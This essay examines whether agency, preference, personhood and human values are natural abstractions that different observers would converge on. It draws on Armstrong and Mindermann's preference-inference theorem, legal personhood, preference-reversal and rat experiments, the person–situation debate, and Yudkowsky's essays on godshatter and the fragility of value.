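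In physics, two people moving relative to each other measure different speeds for the same train, but each can calculate the other's figure exactly. Nobody has an equivalent rule for converting one observer's judgments of agency into another's. Until someone finds one, convergence on agency depends on observers choosing similar frames. Abel and colleagues mention predictive power, which was Dennett's criterion, as one possible principle for choosing a frame.

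Agency still has a good claim to be a natural abstraction, provided it comes in degrees and observers specify the system and the time period. People count as agents on almost any frame that helps predict their behavior. Thermostats are borderline cases because they count as agents on only some of these frames.

### One person, three sets of preferences

Something can resemble an agent without having fixed preferences. Wentworth's example in the AXRP interview is a stock market whose traders together hold 100 Apple shares and 100 Google shares, and later hold 150 of each. The rate at which they will then exchange Apple for Google shares, such as one to one or two to one, depends on the earlier trades, because some sequences of trades leave more of the wealth with people who like Apple. The market has no single utility function (a fixed scale of how good each outcome is), yet outsiders cannot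 extract free money from it, which many theorists took to be the mark of a system that has one.

Inferring a single person's preferences is a problem even if they are fixed. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) divides a person's conduct into two unobserved parts, a reward function and a planner. The reward function R assigns a number to how much she wants each action in each situation. The planner p, which includes all her intelligence, biases and lapses, turns a reward function into a policy π, which is what she does in every possible situation. An observer who knows π has to find a planner and a reward function for which p(R) = π.

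Suppose Nadia orders tea at breakfast and, before early shifts, stays up until one in the morning on her phone. Her friends say she wants the tea and that the late nights are a lapse. At least three other interpretations predict all of her behavior equally well.

| Reading | How Nadia chooses | What she wants |
|---|---|---|
| Rational | She takes the action with the highest reward | 1 for whatever she actually does, 0 for anything else |
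| Anti-rational | She takes the action with the lowest reward | −1 for whatever she actually does, 0 for anything else |
| Indifferent | She follows the same routine whatever the rewards | 0 for everything |

On the rational reading, Nadia never has a lapse and wants every late night, while on the anti-rational reading she hates tea and always fails to avoid it. Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that every reward function is compatible with every policy. The proof uses a planner that produces the policy π whatever reward function it receives, so Nadia's conduct is consistent with her wanting only stamps. Watching her for longer would not help identify her reward function, because π already covers what she does in every situation. That includes her answer if a friend asked whether she wanted to go to bed, which would be one more action to interpret.

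Scientists usually deal with this sort of ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. One measure of simplicity is K(x), the length of the shortest program that produces x. If a planner p and reward function R fit Nadia's conduct, running p on R generates her policy π, so K(π) is at most slightly more than K(p, R). A few lines of code turn π into any of the three readings in the table, so the K of each reading is at most slightly more than K(π). All three are therefore about as simple as any explanation that fits her conduct can be.

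The friends' reading is probably longer, because it must also specify which of Nadia's acts are lapses and how serious they are. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's preferences would have to include the size of each such bias. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this makes the reading longer but do not prove it, and their other results assume a programming language without contrived shortcuts. Even if the friends' reading is short, an opposite reading is about as short, because reversing both the planner and the reward function adds almost nothing to a program. For example, "Nadia hates tea and usually gets what she hates" is about as simple as "Nadia wants tea and usually gets what she wants".

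The ambiguity would matter to anyone trying to help Nadia. Take the reward function with the widest gap between the best and worst results a helper could achieve. If Nadia wants what this function rewards, the loss is the difference between the best result and the helper's actual result. If she wants the opposite, the loss is the difference between the actual result and the worst one. Whatever the helper does, these two losses add up to the whole gap, so one of them must be at least half of it.

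Mediation and redundancy remove some of the ambiguity. In the rational and anti-rational readings, the reward function is a list of everything Nadia does. The list is not redundant, because the entries for her evenings cannot be inferred from those for her breakfasts. In the indifferent reading, the reward function is a constant. It does not mediate, because a constant cannot account for any connection between breakfasts and evenings. If a smaller set of wants influences both, these conditions could identify it, though whether one person's values are that stable is a separate question. They could not, however, distinguish those wants from their exact opposites, because R and −R contain the same information.

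### Do observers share the missing assumptions?

People constantly judge what others want and when they are being irrational, and these judgments often match. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share "normative assumptions" about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that they could not have learned these assumptions from observation alone. If all capable minds shared them, preference could still be a natural abstraction.

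The most likely candidate is the assumption that creatures are fairly good at getting what they want. Natural selection doesn't justify this assumption, because it acts only on what animals do. An animal that wanted to starve but reliably did the opposite of what it wanted would eat as well as one that wanted food and sought it. A better defence, close to Dennett's view, is that "wanting" means whatever makes sense of a creature as fairly competent. Any mind that had the concept would then have the assumption, and saying that Nadia secretly hates tea would be a misuse of the word.

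That defence settles whether Nadia wants something or its opposite, but not which of her acts are lapses, and people agree on that only to a limited extent. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a comparison in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. They also cite a study of the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles in which many people depart from standard decision theory. Participants disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. If people cannot agree on what counts as an error, we have little reason to expect aliens or AI systems to reach the same answer independently.

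Looking inside a person's brain would help us work out what they want if we could interpret what we found. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who has a very strong hand that only one unlikely hand could beat. Her opponent, Bob, bets confidently, and Alice calls. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and have concluded from his behaviour that he has the unlikely hand. Her wants are opposite and her beliefs differ in the two explanations, but she acts rationally in both. We could tell from her reasoning whether she was relying on the cards or on Bob's behaviour, but only if we already knew which parts of her brain represented the cards, Bob and winning.

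The causal test of agency depends on a similar assumption, that agents choose whatever best serves their goals. This assumption lets Kenton and colleagues identify cheese as the mouse's goal. A mouse that hated cheese but always chose the action that served its goals worst would behave the same way in every experiment as one that wanted cheese and chose well. Capable observers should therefore converge on what a creature's behaviour responds to and steers towards. They will converge on its preferences only as far as they also agree about how it makes mistakes, so the case that preference is a natural abstraction is weaker than the case for agency.

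### What makes something a person

Philosophers have proposed different accounts of the essence of personhood. John Locke held that a person is a thinking being that can consider itself as the same self at different times and places. He also called "person" a forensic term, because people use it to assign responsibility for actions. Others have held that the essence is consciousness or rationality. Animalists hold that each of us is a human organism and stays the same individual for as long as that organism lives, whatever happens to its memories.

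In everyday life we seldom have to choose between these theories, because the usual marks of a person occur together. If a stranger tells you her name, you can infer that she remembers yesterday, that others can hold her responsible next week for what she does today, and that she can legally own property. "Person" supports these inferences in the same way that "blegg" supports a guess that an object contains vanadium. A newborn baby has legal rights but no responsibilities, but this exception doesn't undermine the concept of a person, just as a purple blegg doesn't undermine the concept of a blegg.

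Derek Parfit's fission case separates identity from psychological continuity, which otherwise always occur together. Surgeons divide a woman's brain and transplant each half into a new body. Parfit supposes that either half can support all her memories, character and intentions, so both of the people who wake up have them. If only one transplant had succeeded, most people would say that she had survived, and it would be odd if a second success killed her. But she can't be identical to both people, because they are not identical to each other, and there is no reason to pick one of them. Parfit concluded that psychological continuity, rather than identity, is what matters in survival. One person can be psychologically continuous with two later people.

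David Lewis replied that two people were present all along and shared a body until the operation. This preserves the logic of identity, but it makes the number of people in a room today depend on what surgeons do next year. On either view, our existing practices don't settle how to treat the two people after the operation. If the woman owed £10,000, her creditor could claim it from either of them, half from each, or the full sum from both, and we can't choose between these using the ordinary concept of a person. "The same person" and "psychologically continuous" carried the same information until the operation, but afterwards an observer needs both, just as an observer of a piston needs the pressure as well as the temperature.

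Fission is imaginary, but corporations are not. They own property, sign contracts and outlive their founders, without any awareness of themselves. Software separates the marks in another way, since an operator can pause a program, restore it from last week's backup or run a thousand copies at once. Suppose that an AI system signs a contract, its operator copies it, and one copy breaks the contract. All the copies have the same record of having signed, but only one of them did anything wrong. (Counting the votes of copied minds raises a similar problem.)

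### Personhood as a bundle of obligations

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) respond to such cases in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* by giving up the search for an essence of personhood. They argue that communities have repeatedly made and remade the category of person to solve practical problems, rather than discovering who belongs in it. They define personhood as a bundle of obligations attached to something that others can identify and address. The bundle includes responsibilities, which the entity owes to others, and rights, which others owe to it. Communities can assign parts of the bundle separately, as they do with property when someone may use a piece of land but not sell it. An AI system might be subject to legal penalties without being able to vote, or be able to make contracts whether or not anyone thinks it is conscious.

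Leibo and colleagues offer two precedents from law. Ships can do great harm while their owners are abroad or hidden behind shell companies, so maritime law lets a claimant sue the ship itself, and a court may seize and sell it to pay a judgment. The Whanganui River in New Zealand became a legal person in 2017 because local Māori regard it as an ancestor to whom they have duties. The ship's status mainly concerns what it owes, while the river's mainly concerns what others owe to it, and neither depends on consciousness. They would apply the maritime approach to an AI system that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies. If it caused harm, a court could seize its funds or "arrest" its software.

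This works less well for software than for ships, because a court that seizes a program may leave identical copies running elsewhere. Leibo and colleagues suggest giving each AI system a stable address, through official registration or a cryptographic identity. Registration could help, but a program that can copy itself might also copy its cryptographic key. A court would then have to decide whether the obligations belong to the key, the program or each running copy.

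A more basic objection is that usefulness seems to be the wrong standard for some of the bundle. Slave owners found it useful to deny that the people they enslaved were full persons, and they were wrong even where the whole community agreed. Leibo and colleagues hold that calling something a person is an emphatic political claim that its bundle of obligations should take priority over other considerations. This describes what abolitionists were doing, but it doesn't explain why they were right. Someone who thinks they were right because enslaved people could suffer, plan and love their children is again appealing to facts about those people.

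Personhood could be a natural concept even if Leibo and colleagues are right that communities confer it, just as laws may be natural. The greater threat to its naturalness is that the marks of personhood are bundled differently in different cases. If you know that a ship is a legal person, you know that you can sue it, but not whether it can suffer or remember, and you would learn something different from the river's legal personhood. Beyond ordinary humans, "person" therefore fails mediation, because an observer who knows that something is a person still has to find out about each mark separately.

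Some components of personhood may be more natural than personhood as a whole. One is accountability, because any society whose members trade with strangers needs someone or something to hold to a bargain. Traders who had never heard of maritime law might well invent a similar rule for holding ships liable. The capacity to suffer may also be more natural, since whether a creature has it does not depend on what a community finds convenient. "Person" remains a good summary of the adults most of us meet, but it is a misleading guide to what to expect from a corporation or a copied program.

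## Testing whether one person's values form a single stable variable

Behaviour alone doesn't determine what a person prefers, so anyone who wants to know what Nadia values must assume that she is fairly good at getting what she values. They must also assume that her values are stable. She may have a set of values that lasts from day to day, with her choices and feelings as noisy evidence of it. Or she may have many habits and impulses, each triggered by particular circumstances, with "her values" as a loose name for all of them. In that case, two people who knew her in different circumstances might form different concepts of what she values, and neither would be mistaken.

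### Values as the pattern behind rewards

Wentworth and Lorell's *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* (2024) defends the idea of stable values with an analogy. A television shows a computer-generated object, a "squirgle", that exists nowhere else. A viewer can still recognize it over time, predict that a shiny spot on it will still be there later, and notice a scratch she had missed. The squirgle is a thing exactly to the extent that treating the images as views of one object makes them easier to compress. Harry Potter is a thing in the same sense, although no such boy exists.

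In their account, the brain's reward signals correspond to the images, and a person's values are whatever consistent valuation would compactly explain those signals. A person treats her rewards as evidence about her values, and she can be wrong about them, as about anything else. Whether such a valuation exists is an empirical question, like whether a flock of hens has a pecking order.

The account also separates a change in values from a change in beliefs about them. If the screen shows one squirgle for an hour and a different one afterwards, the squirgle has changed. If a viewer notices a feathery patch that was visible all along, only her beliefs have changed. Pregnancy and ageing can change what a person finds rewarding, and the effect can last for years, so Wentworth and Lorell count it as a change in values. In their example of a change in belief, someone who thinks he values power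 is surprised to feel squeamish about stepping on others to get it. If he would have felt that way at any earlier time, he has learned something about values he already had.

### Rats that suddenly wanted salt

*Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* (Byrnes, 2024) describes a good test of this distinction, an experiment by Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge. They used rats that had never been short of salt. A lever came out of the cage wall for eight seconds, and then a device sprayed extremely salty water into the rat's mouth. The rats soon treated the lever as nasty, and one stayed pressed against the opposite wall. The experimenters then injected the rats with chemicals that made them feel severely deprived of salt. The next time the lever appeared, the rats jumped on it and gnawed it, although they had never enjoyed water that salty.

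One commenter on Wentworth and Lorell's essay thought it more helpful to say that such rats had always valued homeostasis, meaning a balanced internal state, than that they had switched from disliking salt to liking it. The reply was that the rats' values stayed the same if one valuation explains the rewards before and after the injection more compactly than two would, and changed otherwise. The rule "salt is good when the body lacks it and bad otherwise" covers both periods, and its advantage over two separate valuations grows each time a rat switches between lacking salt and having enough.

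Brain recordings support a rule of this kind. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that the taste of salt normally reduced the activity of rats' dopamine neurons, which are central to reward. After sodium depletion, the same taste produced larger peaks of activity than sugar did.

However, "always valued homeostasis" is a broader claim than the rule about salt. Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine trained hungry rats to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. For the test, the rats were thirsty but not hungry, and the lever and chain were disconnected. Only rats that had previously drunk sugar water while thirsty pressed the lever more often than they pulled the chain. A rat that valued homeostasis and knew which device gave a drink should have favoured the lever without that experience.

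The salt-deprived rats had no experience of enjoying salt, yet they acted at once. This counts against a reply Wentworth and Lorell could make about the inexperienced rats, that they valued a drink when thirsty but had not yet found out that they did. Byrnes explains the difference between the two groups by timing. An innate circuit in the hypothalamus and brainstem receives predictions of what is about to happen to the body, and in a salt-deprived rat it responds to a prediction of salt with a signal that makes the rat approach. These predictions fade quickly if there is a delay or an extra step before the outcome. The salty water came as soon as the lever went back, whereas the thirsty rats would have had to walk to a tray and open a flap.

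Dickinson and Balleine also found an effect of timing within a single task. Rats trained hungry and tested full kept pressing the lever for food but did not open the flap to get it. Rats trained full and tested hungry pressed slowly but often opened the flap. An observer who watched only the lever would conclude that the full rats wanted food more than the hungry ones did, while one who watched only the flap would conclude the opposite. If "how much this rat wants food" were a natural latent over the two actions, each action alone would reveal it.

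### Drugs and self-image

Wentworth and Lorell also use their analogy to explain why a drug rush is poor evidence of what someone values. When half of a television screen turns solid blue, the viewer concludes that the television is faulty, because she knows televisions fail this way. People likewise know that drugs interfere with rewards, so they can discount the rush.

Byrnes objected that plenty of people don't discount a drug's pull, and instead say that the drug is wonderful and they want more. He distinguishes between finding something attractive and finding the idea of oneself pursuing it attractive. Someone who feels the pull but dislikes the thought of being a drug user will describe it as an intrusion, while someone who likes the thought will call it a desire. The dislike may come from what her friends think rather than from any discovery about her brain. His other example is a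 person whose allergy pill makes her more and more tired. At first she resents the tiredness, but eventually she says "screw getting my work done" and goes to bed, and by then she sees rest as what she wants.

A reply in the same discussion was that the account already allows for this. If a drug and the thought of oneself taking it produce different rewards, a person can value the two differently. That is true, but it does not explain which rewards are faulty. Suppose two people get the same rush, and only one is ashamed of it. If the rush is a fault in the signal, it should be a fault in both cases, whatever either of them thinks of drug users. To treat the cases differently, Wentworth and Lorell would have to give the shame more authority than the rush, and both are rewards or punishments. (Whether reflection could provide that authority is a question about idealized values.)

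Another commenter imagined someone who loses all her reward signals but has a device for programming new ones. She would probably recreate her old excitement at solving problems and her disgust at eating bugs. To do this she would have to consult her values, which suggests that they are more than a pattern in her rewards. The reply compared her to an engineer who restores a wiped database from a temporary copy, even though the database is normally the authority on what the records are. The comparison works if people's beliefs about their values normally follow their rewards, but the commenter pointed out that people sometimes try to make the things they value more rewarding.

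Rewards may also not be enough to determine a person's values, because a reward signal does not specify what earned it. In *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, Aronowitz argues that how a human mind divides the world into situations and options is part of the basis for what it values, and doesn't merely reflect values it already has. If so, two people could receive identical rewards and still come to value different things.

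### Preferences that depend on the question

If a person's value is stable, different ways of asking about it should give the same answer. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) tested this with pairs of bets that had nearly the same average payoff. One bet in each pair offered a very good chance of a small prize, such as a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The other offered a modest chance of a large prize, such as a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. In the first experiment, 173 students said which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later, they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each.

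The students chose the likely bet about half the time. But 127 of them (73%) put a higher price on the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the likely bet. The opposite reversal was rare, and 144 students never made it. The students who reversed rated their preferences as strongly as those who were consistent, so they were not merely indifferent.

Lichtenstein and Slovic think people use different methods to price a bet and to choose between bets. Someone setting a price starts with the amount she could win and adjusts it downwards, usually by too little. Someone choosing between bets can compare them feature by feature and has no such starting point. In a second experiment, with 49 pairs of bets, the amount people could win affected the prices they offered but not their choices, while the amount they could lose affected their choices but not their prices.

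A third experiment, with 14 students, used real money and asked for every answer three times. Six students always made the predicted reversal and five sometimes did. Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed 11 of the students and urged them to resolve their reversals. One had chosen the likely bet all three times, but priced it at 400 points each time and the long shot at 500, 650 and finally 550. Someone could sell him the long shot for 550 points, swap it for the likely bet, which he preferred, and buy that back for 400, leaving him 150 points poorer and with neither bet. Six of the 11 changed an answer after a little persuasion, and three more did after hearing about this trick. The other two insisted that their answers reflected their true feelings.

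Many psychologists have concluded that people construct a preference when asked, rather than report a stored one. But a method of asking can also distort a preference that does exist. *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024) reproduced the reversal and then removed it by changing the units. People stated an equivalent probability of winning for each lottery instead of a price, because a probability is easier to compare with a simple lottery than an amount of money is. They then valued the safer lotteries more highly, in line with their choices. A similar change removed the reversal for delayed payments.

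Noise in people's answers further complicates the evidence. Lichtenstein and Slovic tested whether careless answers alone could explain their results. They let p be the probability that a student truly prefers the likely bet, allowed one error rate for choices and another for prices, and solved for p(1 − p). For the first experiment, the solution was 0.295, which is impossible because p(1 − p) cannot exceed 0.25. But this test assumes that every student has the same error rates. O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, allow people to differ in both their preferences and their errors. Suppose everyone in a group slightly prefers the safer bet, and their answers reflect this 90% of the time when they choose but only 60% of the time when they name prices. The two methods will then give very different totals, even though nobody's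 preference has changed.

O'Donoghue and colleagues reanalysed 323 earlier experiments and 424 newer ones. In most of them, more people preferred the safer option when choosing than when valuing, as the literature would predict. Yet the totals were statistically consistent with stable preferences in 80–90% of the experiments. The newer experiments also recorded choices and valuations by the same people, which allowed a much more powerful test. Assuming that preferences and errors follow normal distributions, this test rejected stable preferences in about 80% of 84 groupings of the data. Choices were more cautious than valuations in about half the groupings and less cautious in the rest. O'Donoghue and colleagues say that a rejection does not show whether the preferences are unstable or the assumption about distributions is wrong.

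Gambles are probably a hard test of whether preferences are stable, since few people have settled views about a 33% chance of $16. People have much more practice at deciding whether to keep a promise. The experiments show that repeating one kind of question is a poor test of whether someone has a stable preference. The student who priced the likely bet at 400 points three times would have seemed consistent if nobody had also asked him to choose between the bets.

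### Values as learned responses to context

Alex Turner and Quintin Pope's shard theory would explain why context matters so much. According to *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary by the Center for Human-Compatible AI, they treat values as influences on decisions, called shards, that particular contexts activate. For instance, when a friend smiles, a person's reward circuits strengthen the thoughts that came just before, such as deciding to visit the friend or tell a joke. Over time she acquires a friendship shard, which affects her decisions in situations like those in which it formed.

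Turner and Pope's main example is a baby who likes juice. The sweet taste first reinforces grabbing a pouch in front of him. Later it reinforces moving around to find the pouch, and later still imagining where it might be. The juice shard can then influence quite elaborate plans, but mainly when something brings juice to mind. A person with many shards might be generous with friends and ruthless at work without any general attitude to generosity that explains both.

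*Shard theory is it true for humans* compares shard theory with findings from psychology and neuroscience. It finds good support for the role the theory gives to context but argues that the theory neglects conscious control. For example, a man may reach for a carton of juice but stop because he remembers that it belongs to a colleague. People also learn many of their long-term aims by imitation and instruction, without being rewarded for each one. Conscious thought can therefore connect situations that conditioning would keep separate, and make a person's behavior more coherent. But impulses often override it, such as when people are dieting.

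In a related argument, Walasek and Brown (2023) propose that people have no single scale for comparing all their options. Instead, people compare options only by more specific standards, which may depend on their goals or current state. If so, combining these standards into one ranking is like combining the votes of several people. Arrow's impossibility theorem, which shows that no voting method can satisfy all of a short list of reasonable conditions, would then limit how consistent even one person can be.

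Wentworth answers shard theorists with the point he made about pecking orders and temperature, that a good account of the parts does not rule out a pattern in the whole. A person's shards could be so numerous, and so regular in their combined effect, that one variable summarizes them. The point is sound, but gases have temperatures because of particular facts about molecules, and a gas far from equilibrium may have no single temperature. Whether one variable can summarize a person's shards depends on how her conduct in one context relates to her conduct in another.

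### How many contexts does an observer need?

Suppose that Nadia either values honesty or does not, and that an observer begins by thinking the two equally likely. The observer then sees her in one context, such as filling in an expenses claim. With probability e, her conduct there points the wrong way. The residual entropy is

H(V|X) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

where V is the value and X is what the observer saw. If e is 5%, 0.29 of the original one bit of uncertainty remains. If e is 30%, 0.88 bits remain, so a single context reveals very little and the value is far from redundant.

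The observer can improve redundancy by pooling contexts into batches. We first assume that the errors are independent, so that for someone who already knows Nadia's values, knowing whether she lapsed in one context doesn't help predict whether she will lapse in another. Mediation is then exact, and the middle column below shows how quickly redundancy improves with batch size when each context has a 30% error.

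| Contexts in a batch | Bits remaining, independent errors | Bits remaining, one mood throughout |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| 11 | 0.29 | 0.59 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.53 |

Eleven unreliable contexts provide about as much evidence about the value as one reliable context. The value is close to a natural latent over batches of 20 unreliable contexts, even though it is far from one over single contexts.

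Now suppose that Nadia's mood affects everything she does on a given day, and that good and bad moods are equally common. If she values honesty, she acts honestly in 90% of contexts when her mood is good and 50% when it is bad. If she doesn't, the figures are 50% and 10%. The error in a single context is still 30% on average, but errors within a day are no longer independent. For an observer who knows that she values honesty, seeing one lapse raises the probability of a lapse in another context that day from 30% to 43%, and seeing one honest act lowers it to 24%, so her value no longer mediates. The failure is slight for two single contexts, which share about 0.03 bits of information beyond what her value explains. Two batches of 20 contexts from the same day share almost 0.9 bits, because each batch reveals her mood.

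The last column shows that redundancy also gets worse. An honest person in a bad mood behaves exactly like a dishonest person in a good mood, and half of all days fall into one of these two cases. At least half a bit of uncertainty about whether the person is honest therefore remains, however many contexts the observer collects in one day.

Taking each context from a different day fixes this. The errors are then independent and the moods average out, so the middle column applies again. Over a single day, the natural latent is closer to how honest Nadia is inclined to be that day, which depends on both her value and her mood. Her lasting attitude to honesty is a natural latent only over batches that span many moods.

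### Single acts and long averages

Psychologists argued for decades over a version of this problem in the person–situation debate. In the 1920s, Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of American schoolchildren opportunities to cheat, lie and steal. A child's honesty on one test only weakly predicted honesty on another, with an average correlation of about 0.23. In 1968, Walter Mischel reviewed a wide range of such evidence and found that correlations between behaviour in different situations seldom exceeded 0.3. He concluded that broad personality traits predicted behaviour much less well than most psychologists assumed.

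If each context reveals a yes-or-no value with error rate e, and the errors are independent, the correlation between two contexts is (1 − 2e)². An error rate of 5% gives a correlation of 0.81, and 30% gives 0.16. Mischel's ceiling of 0.3 corresponds to an error rate of about 23%, so single acts are much more like the unreliable context than the reliable one.

Seymour Epstein replied in 1979 that Mischel's evidence came from samples of behaviour that were too small. He had people keep daily records of their feelings and conduct. Correlations between single days were usually below 0.3, but correlations between averages over about two weeks were often above 0.8. A standard formula gives a similar result. If single observations correlate at r, averages of n of them should correlate at nr/(1 + (n − 1)r), which is 0.86 for 14 days and r = 0.3.

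William Fleeson's 2001 study supported both Mischel's claim about single acts and Epstein's claim about averages. Participants reported several times a day, for two or three weeks, how sociable, conscientious and so on they were being. A typical person's behaviour ranged over almost the whole scale, yet people's averages in one part of the study correlated at about 0.9 with their averages in the rest.

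This is encouraging but indirect evidence that a person has stable values. The correlations measure whether people keep their positions relative to one another, and they concern traits rather than values. For example, a sociable person may go to parties out of loneliness and wish she valued them less.

A person's average behavior can also be stable because each week brings a similar mix of situations. Suppose Nadia never lies to friends, always lies to customers, and spends half her time with each. She will be honest about half the time in any ordinary week. But you could not tell from her conversations with friends how she treats customers, so no single degree of honesty is redundant across the two kinds of conversation. Mischel and Yuichi Shoda later found such stable patterns among children at a summer camp, where one child might reliably become aggressive when other children teased him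 but not when adults told him off.

Someone who wants to know whether Nadia has a single attitude to honesty should therefore compare long records from different parts of her life. If she takes a job unlike any she has had, even an accurate average of her past behaviour may poorly predict what she will do there.

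## Allowing for the evolutionary origin of human values

Even if Nadia's attitude to honesty is stable and widely shared, it may be an accident of how humans evolved. A species with a different history would presumably value different things, which seems to count against human values being a natural abstraction. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of AI, made the evolutionary part of this argument in two well-known essays.

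### Many drives from one process

Natural selection favours genes that leave more copies of themselves than their rivals do. Yudkowsky's *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007) asks why it did not produce people who care only about spreading their genes. Such people would not need a separate drive to eat, since they would know that food helps them reproduce. They would also see no point in sex with contraception.

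Yudkowsky's explanation is that planning evolved late. For millions of years animals could learn from rewards but could not plan far ahead. No animal could work out that sugar eaten in autumn becomes fat, which would get it through the winter to mate in spring, but an animal that liked sweet things would eat the sugar anyway. Selection therefore produced separate rewards for eating, building nests, helping siblings, forming alliances and much else, each of which had tended to accompany reproduction. When human ancestors began to plan, they planned how to get those rewards. He calls the resulting collection of drives "godshatter".

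Genetic fitness explains why each drive exists, but it is a poor summary of what people want now. People use contraception and listen to Bach on CD whether or not doing so helps them reproduce. Someone who knew only that humans descend from successful reproducers could not deduce either habit.

### Boredom as a missing value

*Value is Fragile* (2009), the second essay, considers a mind that has almost every human value but lacks boredom. It might find the best experience available and repeat it forever. Another mind might want the feelings people enjoy but not care whether they reflected anything real, so it could feel that it had helped a friend when it had not. Yudkowsky thinks a future shaped by either mind would be nearly worthless, and that no general principle of intelligence would lead such a mind to correct itself.

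The essay combines two claims that *Complexity of value*, a reference page on the online forum LessWrong, treats separately. The first, complexity, is that a few simple rules can't sum up what people care about. The second, fragility, is that leaving out even a small part of what people care about could produce results most of them would find unacceptable, just as dialling nine digits out of ten correctly doesn't connect you to someone 90% similar to your friend.

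Fragility shows a limit of the mathematics of natural latents, though it is not evidence that observers would form different concepts of human values. The mathematics measures errors in bits and counts every bit equally. Two observers might agree about human values except for one bit, and that bit might be whether people mind endless repetition. The concept they share could predict most of what people do and still be dangerous to give a powerful AI system as its goal.

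An agent that never tries anything new will miss better options, so one might object that boredom is useful to any agent. *In Praise of Boredom* (2009), also by Yudkowsky, replies that exploring doesn't require a taste for novelty. For example, an AI that cares only about making paperclips might have a method that makes 10 per day, and be able to spend a day testing an alternative with a 10% chance of raising output to 11. It gives up 10 paperclips to run the test and gains an average of 0.1 for each remaining day, so the test is worthwhile only if more than 100 days remain afterwards. Once the easy improvements are gone and the chance of success has fallen to 1 in 10,000, that threshold rises to 100,000 days. Once no test is worthwhile, the AI will repeat its best method for as long as it exists, without getting bored.

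People seek novelty even when it brings no such gain. Yudkowsky thinks evolved aliens might or might not do the same. Some might be content to play one video game forever if the pixels changed shade slightly each time. Commenters on the essay also doubted that his version of boredom is typical of humans, since plenty of people happily win the same way year after year or play Mario Kart thousands of times. A need to explore is therefore a much better candidate for a natural abstraction than the human dislike of repetition.

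### One observer who meets humans and one who doesn't

Wentworth's comparison with trees answers part of the godshatter argument, because it shows that something with a messy evolutionary history can still have a simple summary. Whether a mind would form that summary depends on what it has to predict.

Suppose aliens trade with people all over the Earth. They have to predict what people will buy, which deals they will refuse as insulting and what they will fight over. If people are enough alike, what the aliens learn in Lagos will help them in Lima, and a compact account of what people value will take less memory to store than a record of every conversation. The aliens may therefore need the concept of human values, though a narrower concept could be enough if they traded only copper.

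The second crew lives in a distant galaxy and has no evidence that humans exist. None of its observations depend on what humans value, so a concept of human values would not summarize anything it has observed. It may well have the concepts of a goal, an agent and a social animal, but it could not infer from these that creatures with human values exist.

An example from Wentworth suggests that the second crew's ignorance does not count against human values being a natural abstraction. People who have never encountered snow probably have no concept of it, but they would immediately recognize it as a distinct thing if someone took them to a snowy place. We can likewise ask whether the second crew would form the concept of human values if it met us. The claim of naturalness is then conditional on the evidence a mind has, as it already is for snow.

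The crew would probably find values harder to recognize than snow. Someone new to snow can see it, touch it and watch it melt, and one field of snow is much like another. The crew would have to infer values from people's behavior, which would require some idea of how people make mistakes. If the crew seldom acted on impulse, they might take a long time to understand why someone would pay for a gym and never go.

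Several separate lineages of plants evolved into trees, so a botanist from another planet might already have a concept of a tree much like ours, but she would be very unlikely to have the concept of an oak. Human values as a whole are probably more like oaks, but evolution may produce some parts of them repeatedly.

### What intelligent bees would think right

In *The Descent of Man* (second edition, 1874), Charles Darwin considered which parts of morality another species would share. He thought that any animal with strong social instincts would acquire a conscience once it was about as intelligent as a human. In his account, a social animal takes pleasure in company and feels some sympathy for its companions. When a brief desire such as hunger overrides these lasting feelings, an animal with a good memory will later compare the two and feel dissatisfied that it gave in. Language then lets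 the community express what it expects of each member, and habit strengthens obedience.

But Darwin did not expect every such conscience to approve of the same acts. If people grew up under exactly the conditions of hive bees, he wrote, unmarried females would think it "a sacred duty to kill their brothers", and mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters. The philosopher Henry Sidgwick objected that a superior bee would surely look for a milder solution. Darwin doubted it, because many human societies had dealt with similar pressures by killing infant girls. Another critic, Frances Power Cobbe, complained that his bees would reverse the principles of social duty. Darwin answered that the bees' instincts had evolved for the good of their community.

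On Darwin's account, two intelligent social species could therefore both have the concepts of duty and guilt and disagree about whether to kill one's brother. A rule such as "do what benefits the group" might cover both species, but nobody could use it to predict what either would condemn without also knowing how the species lives. (Whether societies of very different agents would arrive at the same rules of cooperation is a further question.)

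Beekeepers know that worker bees drive the drones out of the hive to die in autumn. They plan for this without wanting to do the same to their own brothers. The trading crew could likewise understand human values without adopting them.

### A short recipe for some values

Human values might have a simpler source than a long list of drives would suggest. Steven Byrnes thinks that a few innate circuits, mostly in the hypothalamus and brainstem, produce much of people's concern for one another. In his sketch, one circuit becomes active when a person thinks about someone else and makes the other person's apparent feelings rewarding or unpleasant, so that a friend's joy feels good and an enemy's feels bad. If the friend's joy is about us, the same circuit makes us enjoy approval. Ordinary learning then determines how we seek that approval, which would explain how a girl can come to love an outfit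 because older teenagers wear it. This is a hypothesis, and nobody has fully traced such a circuit in the human brain.

If the wiring did prove simple, we could put a limit on how complicated a person's values are. As before, K(x) is the length of the shortest program that produces x. If a person's innate drives, her way of learning and her experiences together determine her values, then

K(values) ≤ K(drives) + K(learning) + K(experiences) + c

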